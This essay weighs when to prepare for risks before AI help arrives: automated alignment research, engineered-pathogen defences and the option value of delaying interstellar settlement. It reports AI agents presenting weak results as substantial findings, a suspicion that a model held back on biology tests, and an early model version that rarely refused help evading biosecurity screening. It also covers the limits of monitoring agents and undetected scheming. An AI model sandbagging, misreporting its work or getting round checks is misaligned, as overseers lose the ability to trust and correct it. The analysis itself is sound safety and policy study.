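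Competent AI help with known and measurable failures seems largely to have arrived. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. Searching by hand for a better way to reduce flattery now looks like work that AI will soon take over. People still have to decide which failures to measure and build good tests for them, because an agent has nothing to improve if nobody has thought of the failure. Some failures may also appear only when a system works by itself for days, and experiments on those would take much longer than half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues worry that these slower experiments could cause alignment to fall behind capabilities.

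### Open-ended questions: AI researchers do badly

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research with no score to optimize. Agents running on Opus 4.8 tried to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did not see the papers and could not find the answers online. The human researchers, who had spent months on the questions, reviewed the agents' work. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing power for experiments, and full web access.

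The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review drafts. These reviews identified many of the faults that the humans later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

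Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Developers have also released stronger models since then, so the result may not hold for long. But both experiments used Opus 4.8, which suggests that the difference in tasks explains much of why it succeeded in Chen and colleagues' experiment and failed in this one. Help with alignment research is likely to arrive in stages, and anyone who predicts its arrival from the first benchmark successes will expect help with conceptual work too soon.

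The agents failed because they weren't competent enough, and the reviewers easily saw this. Somebody who had postponed these two questions until AI could answer them would have lost a week and a few thousand dollars. Somewhat better agents could be more dangerous to rely on if they made the same errors of judgement but wrote papers good enough to hide them.

### What Anthropic's 26% measures

Anthropic says its Claude models lead 26% of its AI research and development, but this figure does not measure how far their work can be trusted. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, meaning it did large parts under close direction, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic based these figures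 on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). No standard method exists for such measurements, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work.

The index records who does the work, but not whether the work is right or how much of it concerns alignment. Anthropic's rough estimates for one week of July are that safety received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and notes that safety research often needs people more than computing power. Even so, most of the new AI labour appears to be making systems more capable, which is the imbalance Carlsmith feared.

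Anthropic's staff can directly check only a small part of what its agents do. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, went to a human. Staff also review work as part of their jobs, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. As the agents produce more, Anthropic has to trust AI to decide what people review.

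### Whether trust can grow from one system to the next

Supporters of automated alignment research hope that a modest first handover will lead to better and better help. Bowkis and colleagues describe a process in which people first confirm that an initial system is not scheming. People then work with that system on the research needed to judge the next one, which in turn helps to judge its successor. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, the research at each step may remain feasible. The methods of checking could also improve along the way, as Carlsmith expects.

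The objection is that if people wrongly approve one system, they will use it to help judge the next, so errors will pass from one system to another. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if no system sabotages the research. Developers train AI to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. AI may also make kinds of mistake that people don't expect. And once agents design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later research that uses it.

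Suppose that at each of six steps there is a 2% chance of wrongly approving the next system. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. If better methods halve the risk at every step after the first, the total stays just under 4%. If instead the systems become harder to judge and the risk doubles at every step after the first, the total is about 82%. These numbers are invented, but the dispute is about whether the risk will shrink or grow along the chain. The chain works if people's ability to check grows faster than the difficulty of checking, and the 2026 experiments don't yet show whether it will.

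People could also badly misjudge the risk at a single step. If three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a scheming system, and the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if the tests share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all of them fail when it is, that chance is at least 5%, or fifty times as high. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be especially prone to such shared errors, because many of the AI researchers may be copies of one model with the same training. These AI researchers may also produce so many papers that nobody notices what the papers have in common.

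Science often recovers from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until later experiments and theory corrected them. A more capable AI system might similarly discover what an earlier one got wrong. But the physicists' mistake endangered no one, while people might learn of a mistake about alignment only after releasing a dangerous system. It is therefore most reasonable to hope for later correction in the first few steps, while systems are too weak to do great harm. According to Bowkis and colleagues, current models' written reasoning also often reveals their intentions, which makes misalignment easier to catch. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that a handover which goes well at first can make people complacent and leave little margin for error.

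### What has to come before the handover

People can already leave much of the search for better training methods to AI, but they first need ways to evaluate its work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments in which non-experts use AI on problems that experts can judge, to find out which kinds of assistance lead them to the right answer. They also suggest having one team deliberately hide errors in a body of research to see how many a second team can find. Running such experiments now would show which review methods fail while the consequences are still small. AI can do a growing share of the work, as long as people know the correct answers independently.

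Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts who can give feedback. An AI system may be capable of good conceptual research but fail to do it because nobody has shown it what good research looks like. This is a reason for people to do some conceptual work early, even if AI will eventually do it better. The number of people in the field today is a poor guide to how neglected its problems will be, because AI is adding a huge amount of labour to the measurable problems and much less to the rest.

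Developers also need to prepare to act on what the research finds. A developer that stops to investigate a warning may lose its lead to one that carries on, and if a small lead can become permanent, each has a strong motive to accept a reassuring answer. Developers could decide before seeing the results what evidence would make them delay a release, and who outside the company would see that evidence. Carlsmith also stresses that even an excellent automated researcher needs time to do the research, so the ability to slow the development of more capable systems remains valuable.

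A company that lost confidence in AI's research could in principle return the work to its own staff. This will become harder the longer those staff have gone without doing the work, and the more the company's safety arguments depend on results that only AI has checked. Reversing the handover would be easier if the company kept some people in practice and had them redo a sample of the AI's research from scratch. But this takes time, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to skip it.

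## Engineered pathogens: defences that take years to build

Alignment research is mostly thinking, so trustworthy AI could eventually do most of it. Defence against an engineered pathogen, a virus or bacterium designed or altered to do harm, also requires factories, clinical trials, building work and public consent. An AI system might identify the right defence within an hour, but a government could still need years to put it in place.

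The years it takes to build defences matter because an engineered pathogen could kill so many people. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an engineered pathogen could spread faster, resist treatment and kill almost everyone it infected.

### A vaccine designed in two days

Thinking can be a small part of the time it takes to make a vaccine available, as the first COVID-19 vaccines show. A team in China published the genome of the new virus on 11 January 2020. By 13 January, the American company Moderna and the National Institutes of Health had settled the design of an mRNA vaccine, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. The American medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, authorised the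 vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, about eleven months later.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the design | 11 January to 13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking a first batch, up to the first injection of a volunteer | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials, and preparing the large one | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to its first result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
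| Completing the application | 16 November to 30 November | 14 |
| Review and authorisation | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |
| Total | | 342 |

If the design had taken no time and everything else had gone the same way, the FDA would have authorised the vaccine on 16 December, which would have saved 0.6% of the total time. The other early mRNA vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, followed a similar course and received authorisation on 11 December, after 335 days.

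The same arithmetic applies to any project whose steps follow one another. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of the time, even instantaneous thinking makes the project at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. For *f* = 2/342, the limit is 1.006.

Two days understates the work involved, though, because researchers had already spent years on related coronaviruses and on mRNA technology, so they knew which piece of the virus to use and how to deliver it. Against an unfamiliar pathogen, this groundwork could take far longer than the trials, and AI might remove most of it. AI is already becoming useful for such work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory tests in which proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five of their targets, although specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. So AI could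 greatly speed up the development of a vaccine where nobody has prepared, but trials and manufacture could still take most of a year.

### Which of the later steps AI could shorten

The large trial is the hardest step to shorten. Moderna gave about 30,000 volunteers two injections four weeks apart, with half the volunteers receiving a placebo, and then waited for people to catch the virus. The first result was based on 95 cases of illness, 90 of them in the placebo group. An AI system might have shortened the wait for those cases by picking trial sites where infections were about to rise. It could not have made immunity develop faster or revealed a side effect before it occurred. The FDA also wanted safety data on half the participants for at least two months after their final dose.

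Researchers could have deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers to learn sooner whether the vaccine worked. People proposed this in 2020, and the obstacle was disagreement about whether the risk to the volunteers was acceptable. Better advice might help a society settle such a disagreement, but it is safer to settle it before an emergency.

Manufacturing needs equipment, raw materials and trained staff. AI can improve yields and find substitutes for scarce ingredients, and it may eventually run much of a factory. In 2020, the biggest time saving came from the American government paying companies to produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so that production overlapped with the trials. Even so, supplies remained short for months after authorisation.

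Some delays are purely institutional. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the FDA's advisory meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring the FDA to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. AI can read trial data quickly, but that doesn't shorten a notice period. A legislature can act today to shorten the period for emergencies.

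If AI had removed the design, application and review stages and halved the 133 days before the large trial, which is a generous assumption, authorisation would have come about 100 days earlier, in early September. The vaccine would still have taken around eight months, and the whole process would have been only 1.4 times as fast.

### Defences that have to exist beforehand

If infections double every week, they multiply about 20,000-fold in 100 days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of a new pandemic threat being recognised. This target is the clearest published figure for rapid manufacture, but nobody has yet met it. It also depends on work done before the threat is recognised, such as developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, keeping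 trial networks on standby, and paying to keep factories ready.

People need other protection until a vaccine is ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest infrastructure to identify and track new pathogens, stockpiles of advanced protective equipment, and far-UVC lamps indoors. They do not estimate how long any of these would take, so the best guide is how long similar projects have taken.

*Surveillance by sequencing.* Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers to look for pathogens that nobody knew to test for. If infections double weekly, finding an outbreak three weeks earlier means facing an eighth as many cases. AI could do much of the interpretation. The company Radical Numerics claims that its model can recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a Wired story summarised by Homeland Security Newswire.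 But people still have to collect the samples, equip the laboratories and agree on who sees the results, and they need a long run of ordinary samples before they can tell what is unusual. The United States launched its national sewage monitoring system to track a single known virus, COVID-19's, in September 2020, eight months after its first confirmed case.

Good respirators work against almost any airborne pathogen, so a government can buy them before it knows which pathogen is coming. Buying them during an outbreak is hard because other governments are trying to buy them too. The American national stockpile handed out tens of millions of respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived over ten years later. Replacing them would have taken far less time than that. Respirators typically last about five years in storage, so a stockpile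 needs funding that continues through several elections.

*Air disinfection.* Far-UVC is ultraviolet light that appears able to disinfect the air while people are in the room. Wide use would require many more lamps, electricians to install them, and evidence that years of exposure do no harm. AI can design a better lamp, but it can't shorten a five-year exposure study. Making lamps compulsory would take even longer. The model building code that most American states draw on is updated every three years, states then take more time to adopt it, and new rules mostly apply to new buildings. Hospitals and airports could install lamps voluntarily much sooner.

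Even here, there is a serious argument for delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories and more robots, and estimates that a capable robot could pay for itself in less than six months. After a few years of such growth, a government could order billions of respirators at little cost. If that happened before the danger arrived, buying respirators today would be like screening drugs by hand. But the danger could easily come first, because an attacker needs a laboratory, not an industrial explosion. Cheap robots also would not shorten an exposure study.

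### How close the danger is in late 2026

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus. They had no instructor or written protocols, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

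The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. But people with AI got further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

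This result is less reassuring than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models date from mid-2025, several generations ago, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. However, a real attacker would also have to find a working laboratory, obtain materials and join the steps into one project, none of which the participants had to do.

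Whether better models would help beginners more depends largely on why AI helped so little. If beginners failed because the work requires hands-on practice, better models may not change much for some time. But Homeland Security Newswire reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a policy research institute, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the AI often gave incorrect advice. Newer models tend to make fewer such errors. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models has settled the question.

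Developers' own assessments are more current but less direct. OpenAI rates its models on a scale whose top two levels are High and Critical. Under its 2025 definitions, a High model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, while a Critical model could help an expert create a dangerous new one, or could do the work without people. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI rates both new models High for biology and chemistry and is beginning to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold.

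A High rating rests mainly on tests of knowledge and planning, and Hong and colleagues found that strong scores on such tests can mislead. In October, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, to approved organisations only. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model scored 85% on one test of hazardous knowledge, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. That score counts every refusal as a correct answer, on the assumption that a refusal may hide knowledge. The model passed OpenAI's mark for High capability on three of four tests, but OpenAI cautions that the tests do not fully measure the ability to cause harm.

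Outside testers disagree about whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable in biology than earlier models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and no clear jump in biological capability. Two experts in pandemic science tried to get new threat ideas from a version without safeguards, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes them as judging it weak at this. Sequitur Research found large improvements, according to thezvi, who suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. This is his inference, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on a low score.

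SecureBio's most worrying finding was that an early version of the model, running without its outer filters, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI supplied a corrected version within weeks, and the versions with full safeguards refused such requests throughout. The episode shows that outside testing works, and that a release can depend on someone thinking to run the right test.

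Trained scientists are also a concern. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic said in September it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Hong and colleagues' trial reveals little about how much AI would help trained scientists, because they already have the skills its participants lacked. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that any AI agent has started a weapons project on its own or carried out unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous pathogen.

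Lead times also constrain attackers, who have physical work to do that good advice cannot replace. This has probably protected people so far. But attackers have much less of this work than defenders, because an attack needs only one success by a small team, while defence requires equipping whole populations. Attackers therefore gain more when AI makes the thinking easier for both sides.

### Urgent, but crowded

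Under the arrival test, waiting for AI help is unsafe if the help would come too late to build the defence before the danger arrives. A defence that takes several years to build fails this test. One developer already rates its models High and is preparing for Critical, which is some reason to think the danger could come within those years, though the date remains very uncertain. Delay looks worst for defences whose lead time AI cannot shorten, even if excellent AI advice becomes available next year.

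Mass death is irreversible, which is another reason to start early. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a single release could kill most people on Earth if nobody had made very substantial preparations. A less extreme pandemic need not permanently damage civilisation, since Europe eventually recovered from the Black Death. A government that buys respirators it never uses loses some money and can stop buying them. Published knowledge of a new threat is harder to take back, which is why OpenAI kept its two experts' detailed findings secret.

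First-mover entrenchment and reopening cost matter less here. A group reckless enough to threaten to release a pathogen might gain power through blackmail, but a defence programme doesn't usually lock anyone out, and governments routinely revise purchasing plans and building codes.

Neglectedness is a much weaker reason to start. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a new British AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States has brought in new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), written by a team that works on the subject full-time, presents a strategy with several layers of protection. The field is crowded compared with AI-enabled concentration of power, where Hadshar found a few dozen people working. Someone choosing between the two could reasonably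 conclude that an extra researcher would achieve more on concentration of power.

However, a total for the whole field doesn't show how the money is divided. The British lab's stated purposes are to speed up medical research with AI and to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon. Both are valuable, but neither stocks warehouses with respirators or installs lamps in schools. The RAND approach that Hindustan Times outlines likewise starts with restricting access, screening orders for materials and detecting misuse, and puts deterrence and response last. This kind of prevention may also become less effective as capable models spread beyond the companies that enforce it.

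AI will add a lot of labour to some parts of the field and little to others. Vaccine design, the interpretation of sequencing data and the detection of suspicious requests are mostly cognitive work, and AI companies have commercial reasons to improve at them. Respirator stockpiles, long exposure studies and standby factories need money and time, and are likely to remain short of both. So the conflict between the tests largely disappears for these slower defences, if they are in fact underfunded. The spending on Britain's lab doesn't establish that, and a funder would need to add up the existing budgets for each defence before assuming it.

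Governments can take the cheapest measures without such a survey. They can shorten notice periods for emergencies, agree in advance on trial designs and on whether volunteers may be deliberately infected, and sign contracts that pay manufacturers to keep capacity ready. Safety studies of far-UVC should start early because nobody can speed them up later. Large purchases of far-UVC lamps can wait for the results. Respirators already work, so the only reason not to buy them too soon is that they expire.

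## Settling other star systems: irreversibility and option value

Few choices look more irreversible than settling another star system. Even at the speed of light, an order to stop would take years to reach the settlers, and they would have little reason to obey it. But nobody can send settlers to the stars today, so it is not obvious that anyone needs to work on the problem yet.

### Why the first settlement could last

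The first missions could be uncrewed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes small probes that carry information and enough machinery to start building an industry on arrival. That industry could then build more probes and send them further. Two grams of storage as compact as DNA could hold maps of a million people's neural connections. About 10 billion galaxies are within reach, and accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute.

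Latecomers might never make up a head start, because nothing travels faster than light. A probe at 99% of light speed would take about 10.1 years to reach a star 10 light-years away. Even a rival travelling at almost the speed of light would have to leave within about five weeks to get there first. But if the first probe travelled at 10% of light speed, it would take 100 years, and a rival at 99% could leave almost 90 years later and still arrive first. A head start also matters less over longer distances. Over a million light-years, a probe at 99% of light speed arrives about 10,000 years after light would, which leaves plenty of time for a slightly faster design to overtake it.

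The claim that the first allocation of star systems would last assumes that they are "defence-dominant", meaning that whoever holds one can keep it even against an attacker with far more resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect this. An attacker has to cross an enormous distance, and has less to gain because trade and communication are so slow. The defender could also spread a cloud of dust around the system, which would almost certainly destroy anything arriving at close to light speed. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds that it is hard to hit a target light-years away, and that defenders could threaten to destroy the system's resources if attacked.

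This is conjecture. MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard treatment of the question, and they acknowledge that popular portrayals of interstellar war tend to favour the attacker. An attacker could avoid the worst of the dust by slowing down, but this would give the defenders more warning. A threat to destroy everything works only if the attacker believes the defenders would carry it out. Nobody knows what weapons a civilisation might have after a million more years of research. Jordan Stone, who thinks interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future, is concerned about catastrophes that spread by themselves or have unlimited range, and neither distance nor dust would protect anyone from those.

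If defenders have the advantage, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away some systems, but Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the final allocation would still depend heavily on the starting one. If attackers have the advantage, systems may change hands, but settlement could still be irreversible. Nobody could easily recall thousands of independent settlements or hold them to an agreement, and one of them might cause a disaster that reached all the others.

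### What waiting is worth

Economists have worked out how irreversibility should affect a decision under uncertainty. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. A planner can develop preserved land later but cannot restore developed land, and may learn more about the value of each use in the meantime. A planner who uses only today's average estimates will develop too readily, because those averages leave out the chance to act on new information. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the planner should reduce the expected benefit of development to account for the options it destroys. This adjustment, now usually called "quasi-option value", applies even to a planner who is not risk-averse.

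Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) and named it the "irreversibility effect". He counted a decision as irreversible if it greatly reduces the variety of later choices for a long time. By this definition, settling the stars could be irreversible even if no settlement lasts forever.

Suppose somebody can settle other star systems now or wait. With probability 0.6, settlement would turn out well and be worth 100. With probability 0.4, it would turn out badly and be worth −50, perhaps because the settlers would create huge numbers of suffering digital minds. Never settling is worth 0. Waiting reduces the size of any later payoff by a tenth. These numbers are invented for illustration.

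| Choice | If settlement is good (0.6) | If settlement is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle now | 100 | −50 | 40 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then settle | 90 | −45 | 36 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, settle only if good | 90 | 0 | 54 |

Without learning, waiting lowers the expected value from 40 to 36, a loss of 4. With learning, the planner can avoid the bad case, which raises the value of waiting from 36 to 54. The value of learning is therefore 18, and the net gain from waiting is 18 − 4 = 14. A planner who forgot about learning would compare 40 with 36 and settle immediately, which is the mistake that Arrow, Fisher and Henry warned against.

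Waiting can be better even if learning is uncertain. If learning happens with probability *s*, waiting is worth 36 + 18*s*, which is more than 40 as long as *s* is above about 0.22. Confidence that settlement will turn out well matters more. If that probability is *p*, settling now is worth 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*), while waiting and learning is worth 90*p*, so waiting is better only if *p* is below about 0.83. On these numbers, someone who was already 90% sure that settlement would be good should go ahead.

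The argument also requires that people can learn without acting. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field contains oil, in which case it cannot learn this by waiting. Some facts about distant planets may also be impossible to learn by waiting. But much of what people would want to know before settling other star systems concerns ethics and politics, such as which minds can suffer and who should have a say, and they can study those questions at home.

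A few decades' delay would probably lose far less than a tenth of the value. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that even at 99% of light speed, probes would need 30 billion years to reach most of the accessible galaxies. Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying settlement by over 10 million years. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If waiting lost nothing, waiting and learning would be worth 60 in the example. People who hope to see the settlements themselves, or to profit from them, would lose more from delay.

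### When a rival may settle first

So far the example has only one possible settler. Now suppose that the chance to settle survives the wait only with probability *q*, because a rival may settle first and leave nothing. Waiting is then worth 54*q*, and it beats settling now only if

54*q* > 40, or *q* > 40/54 ≈ 0.74.

Someone who saw a 30% chance of losing everything to a rival would do better to launch at once, even without knowing whether settlement was a good idea. If the delay itself caused no loss, the threshold would fall only to 40/60, or about 0.67. So competition can make waiting the worse choice even when the delay itself causes little loss.

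The assumption that a rival leaves nothing reflects the loser's point of view. Somebody who cares about everyone would also count the expected value of the rival's settlement, *r*. Waiting is then worth 54*q* + *r*(1 − *q*), and the threshold for *q* becomes (40 − *r*)/(54 − *r*). If the rival's settlement would be as good as settling immediately oneself, *r* is 40 and the threshold is zero, so there is no reason to hurry. If the rival would do harm and *r* is −20, the threshold rises to 0.81. The pressure to race therefore depends on how much worse each side expects the other's settlement to be. Two governments might both prefer that everybody wait, yet both launch because each expects the other to launch. An agreement could help by raising *q* for both.

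### Delaying the act and preparing for it

In the example with one possible settler, irreversibility is only a reason to wait, because the settler could get the full 54 by doing nothing until the facts were known. Irreversibility is a reason to start preparing now only if somebody might act before the facts are known, and if starting preparations today would prevent this better than starting later.

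Suppose that *q* would be 0.5 without an agreement. Waiting would then be worth 27, so settling immediately, which is worth 40, would be better. An agreement that raised *q* to 0.95 would make waiting worth 51.3, which is 11.3 more than settling immediately. But if governments could reach an equally good agreement ten years from now, before anyone could launch, starting work on it today would gain nothing. If the later agreement would only raise *q* to 0.9, starting today would be worth 2.7, minus any extra cost of doing the work early.

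Dismantling Jupiter for raw materials would also be irreversible, but nobody needs to prevent it this year because nobody can start it yet. Settling other stars is not much closer. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of light speed would take about as much energy as the world now uses in eight hours, not counting losses or the energy needed to slow down at the destination. No existing engine can do this. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect interstellar settlement to become feasible soon after the first industry in space. People would probably see that industry being built, but the warning might be short if robots were building it.

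### The proposed ban

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary ban on interstellar probes, which is one way to keep *q* high. Forethought proposes a broader ban that would also cover acquiring resources in space. *How to make the future better* recommends such delays to keep options open.

The best reason to seek a ban early is that it may be easier to get before anybody can launch. Experts in space law currently pay little attention to missions beyond the Solar System, so MacAskill and Moorhouse think governments might not object to including a ban in a new treaty. Later, one superpower may be able to expand to other stars while everybody else has very little say. Stone doubts that a weaker superpower could change this by threatening nuclear war, since its leaders would have to be willing to destroy their own country over a share of the galaxy. The weaker superpower would have had more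 influence earlier, when both sides still thought they might lose the race.

A clause that governments accept because they aren't paying attention may not restrain them once they take an interest. States can leave or reinterpret treaties, especially those with no means of enforcement. Later negotiators with AI help might also have to rewrite a ban drafted in the 2020s, because today's negotiators know so little about the probes it would cover. Early work would then raise *q* only slightly. These are good reasons to keep the early effort modest, but a simple clause could still give other states a legal ground to object while they had the power to intervene.

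Any ban would have to define settlement. The two Voyager spacecraft have already reached interstellar space, but they raise no concern about settlement because they cannot build anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no obvious reason why the "seed" of a civilisation would have to weigh more than about 10 grams, so inspectors could not identify a settlement probe by its size and would have to know what it could do.

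Inspectors could also look for launches. A very fast probe needs a huge power source, which would be hard to hide. A one-kilogram probe at 10% of light speed needs only about 1/1,200 as much energy, so a state might launch it secretly, but other states would have decades to overtake it. The easier a probe is to hide, the more time it leaves for a response. This would make a ban more robust, although the response might start the race the ban was supposed to prevent.

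Option value favours a ban that continues until a large majority votes to lift it over one that expires on a fixed date, because people can correct an unnecessary delay but not a mistaken launch. If states cannot agree, a fixed expiry date allows settlement by default, while a continuing ban only prolongs the wait. Forethought recommends clauses that require governments to reauthorise major treaties, including treaties on space resources. A ban on settlement, like a safeguard against a coup, should instead stay in force unless governments vote to lift it, and they could hold such votes regularly.

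A continuing ban has risks too. A few states could refuse to lift it or demand concessions in return for their consent. If settlement would be good, never settling would be an enormous loss. The required majority should therefore be high enough to stop a reckless launch but fall short of unanimity. Governments do not need to decide now on the exact majority or on how to divide up the galaxy.

### If the people who inherit the choice use it badly

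Waiting helps only if somebody later makes good use of the choice. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* raises this problem for a related argument about human extinction. People who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good sometimes argue that civilisation should survive for now, because its members can always decide to end it later, whereas extinction is irreversible. According to the essay, this option will probably be missing in the worst futures, because a society that causes suffering on a vast scale is unlikely to have both the ability and the motivation to stop. If it had both, it would probably not have got into that state.

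The essay quotes Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who make the same point about settling space. They expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI. These agents would make worse decisions about settlement than people could make today, so leaving the decision to them has little value.

The objection is easy to add to the example. In the good case, both careful and careless successors will settle, so their character makes no difference. In the bad case, let *h* be the probability that they hold back when they learn that settlement would be bad. If they settle anyway, the result is −45 instead of 0. Waiting is therefore worth

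54 − 0.4 × 45 × (1 − *h*) = 36 + 18*h*.

The value of learning falls from 18 to 18*h*, and waiting is better than settling now only if *h* is above about 0.22. Waiting could be worse even if most possible successors were wise. If they were wise in 65% of futures, including every future in which settlement is good, they would hold back in only one-eighth of the bad cases, and waiting would be worth 38.25, less than the 40 from settling now. Malicious successors could be worse than careless ones. If they settled only in the bad case, waiting would be worth −18.

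As an objection to a ban, though, this compares waiting with an option that nobody has. People today cannot settle the stars or force their descendants to leave them alone forever, so somebody in the future will make the choice whether or not anyone today values keeping it open. A ban affects when they make it and how many others have to agree. It is useful if the people who decide under the ban are likely to choose better than whoever could launch first. That seems plausible if the ban gives more people a say, but a dictator could also use the extra time to gain complete control. A commenter on the essay points out that keeping options open also leaves open the possibility of losing control and causing a worst-case future.

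Later generations could also keep a ban in place more easily than they could end their own civilisation, which the extinction argument requires of them. If the ban continued by default, they would only have to fail to agree on lifting it, so the rule itself would raise *h*. But the ban would not stop a ruler who could ignore it, which is one reason to work on preventing extreme concentrations of power before turning to the details of interstellar law.

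The essay concludes that some effort should go towards improving the futures in which humanity survives, but it does not recommend raising the risk of extinction. One critic it quotes accepts that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, partly because later generations may discover facts that change how they see the risks. Another passage warns that if settlement starts before enough moral reflection, the distances between settlements could make it much harder for them to cooperate against large-scale suffering. This is an argument for delaying settlement, and it comes from people who doubt that option value is a strong reason to prevent extinction.

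### The dispute over Maxipok

Bostrom's Maxipok rule is that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He has defended preventing such catastrophes partly because of option value. If people are deeply unsure what they should ultimately aim for, they should make sure somebody survives who can find out and act on it. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, argue that this focus is too narrow, because early decisions can permanently make the future much worse without causing an existential catastrophe.

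Their longer paper for Forethought gives an example. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. Let the future be worth 100 if humanity survives without the world government. Its expected value is then 99 without the government and 95 with it. The paper divides the effect of an action into two parts:

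change in value = (*P*ₓ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*₀)

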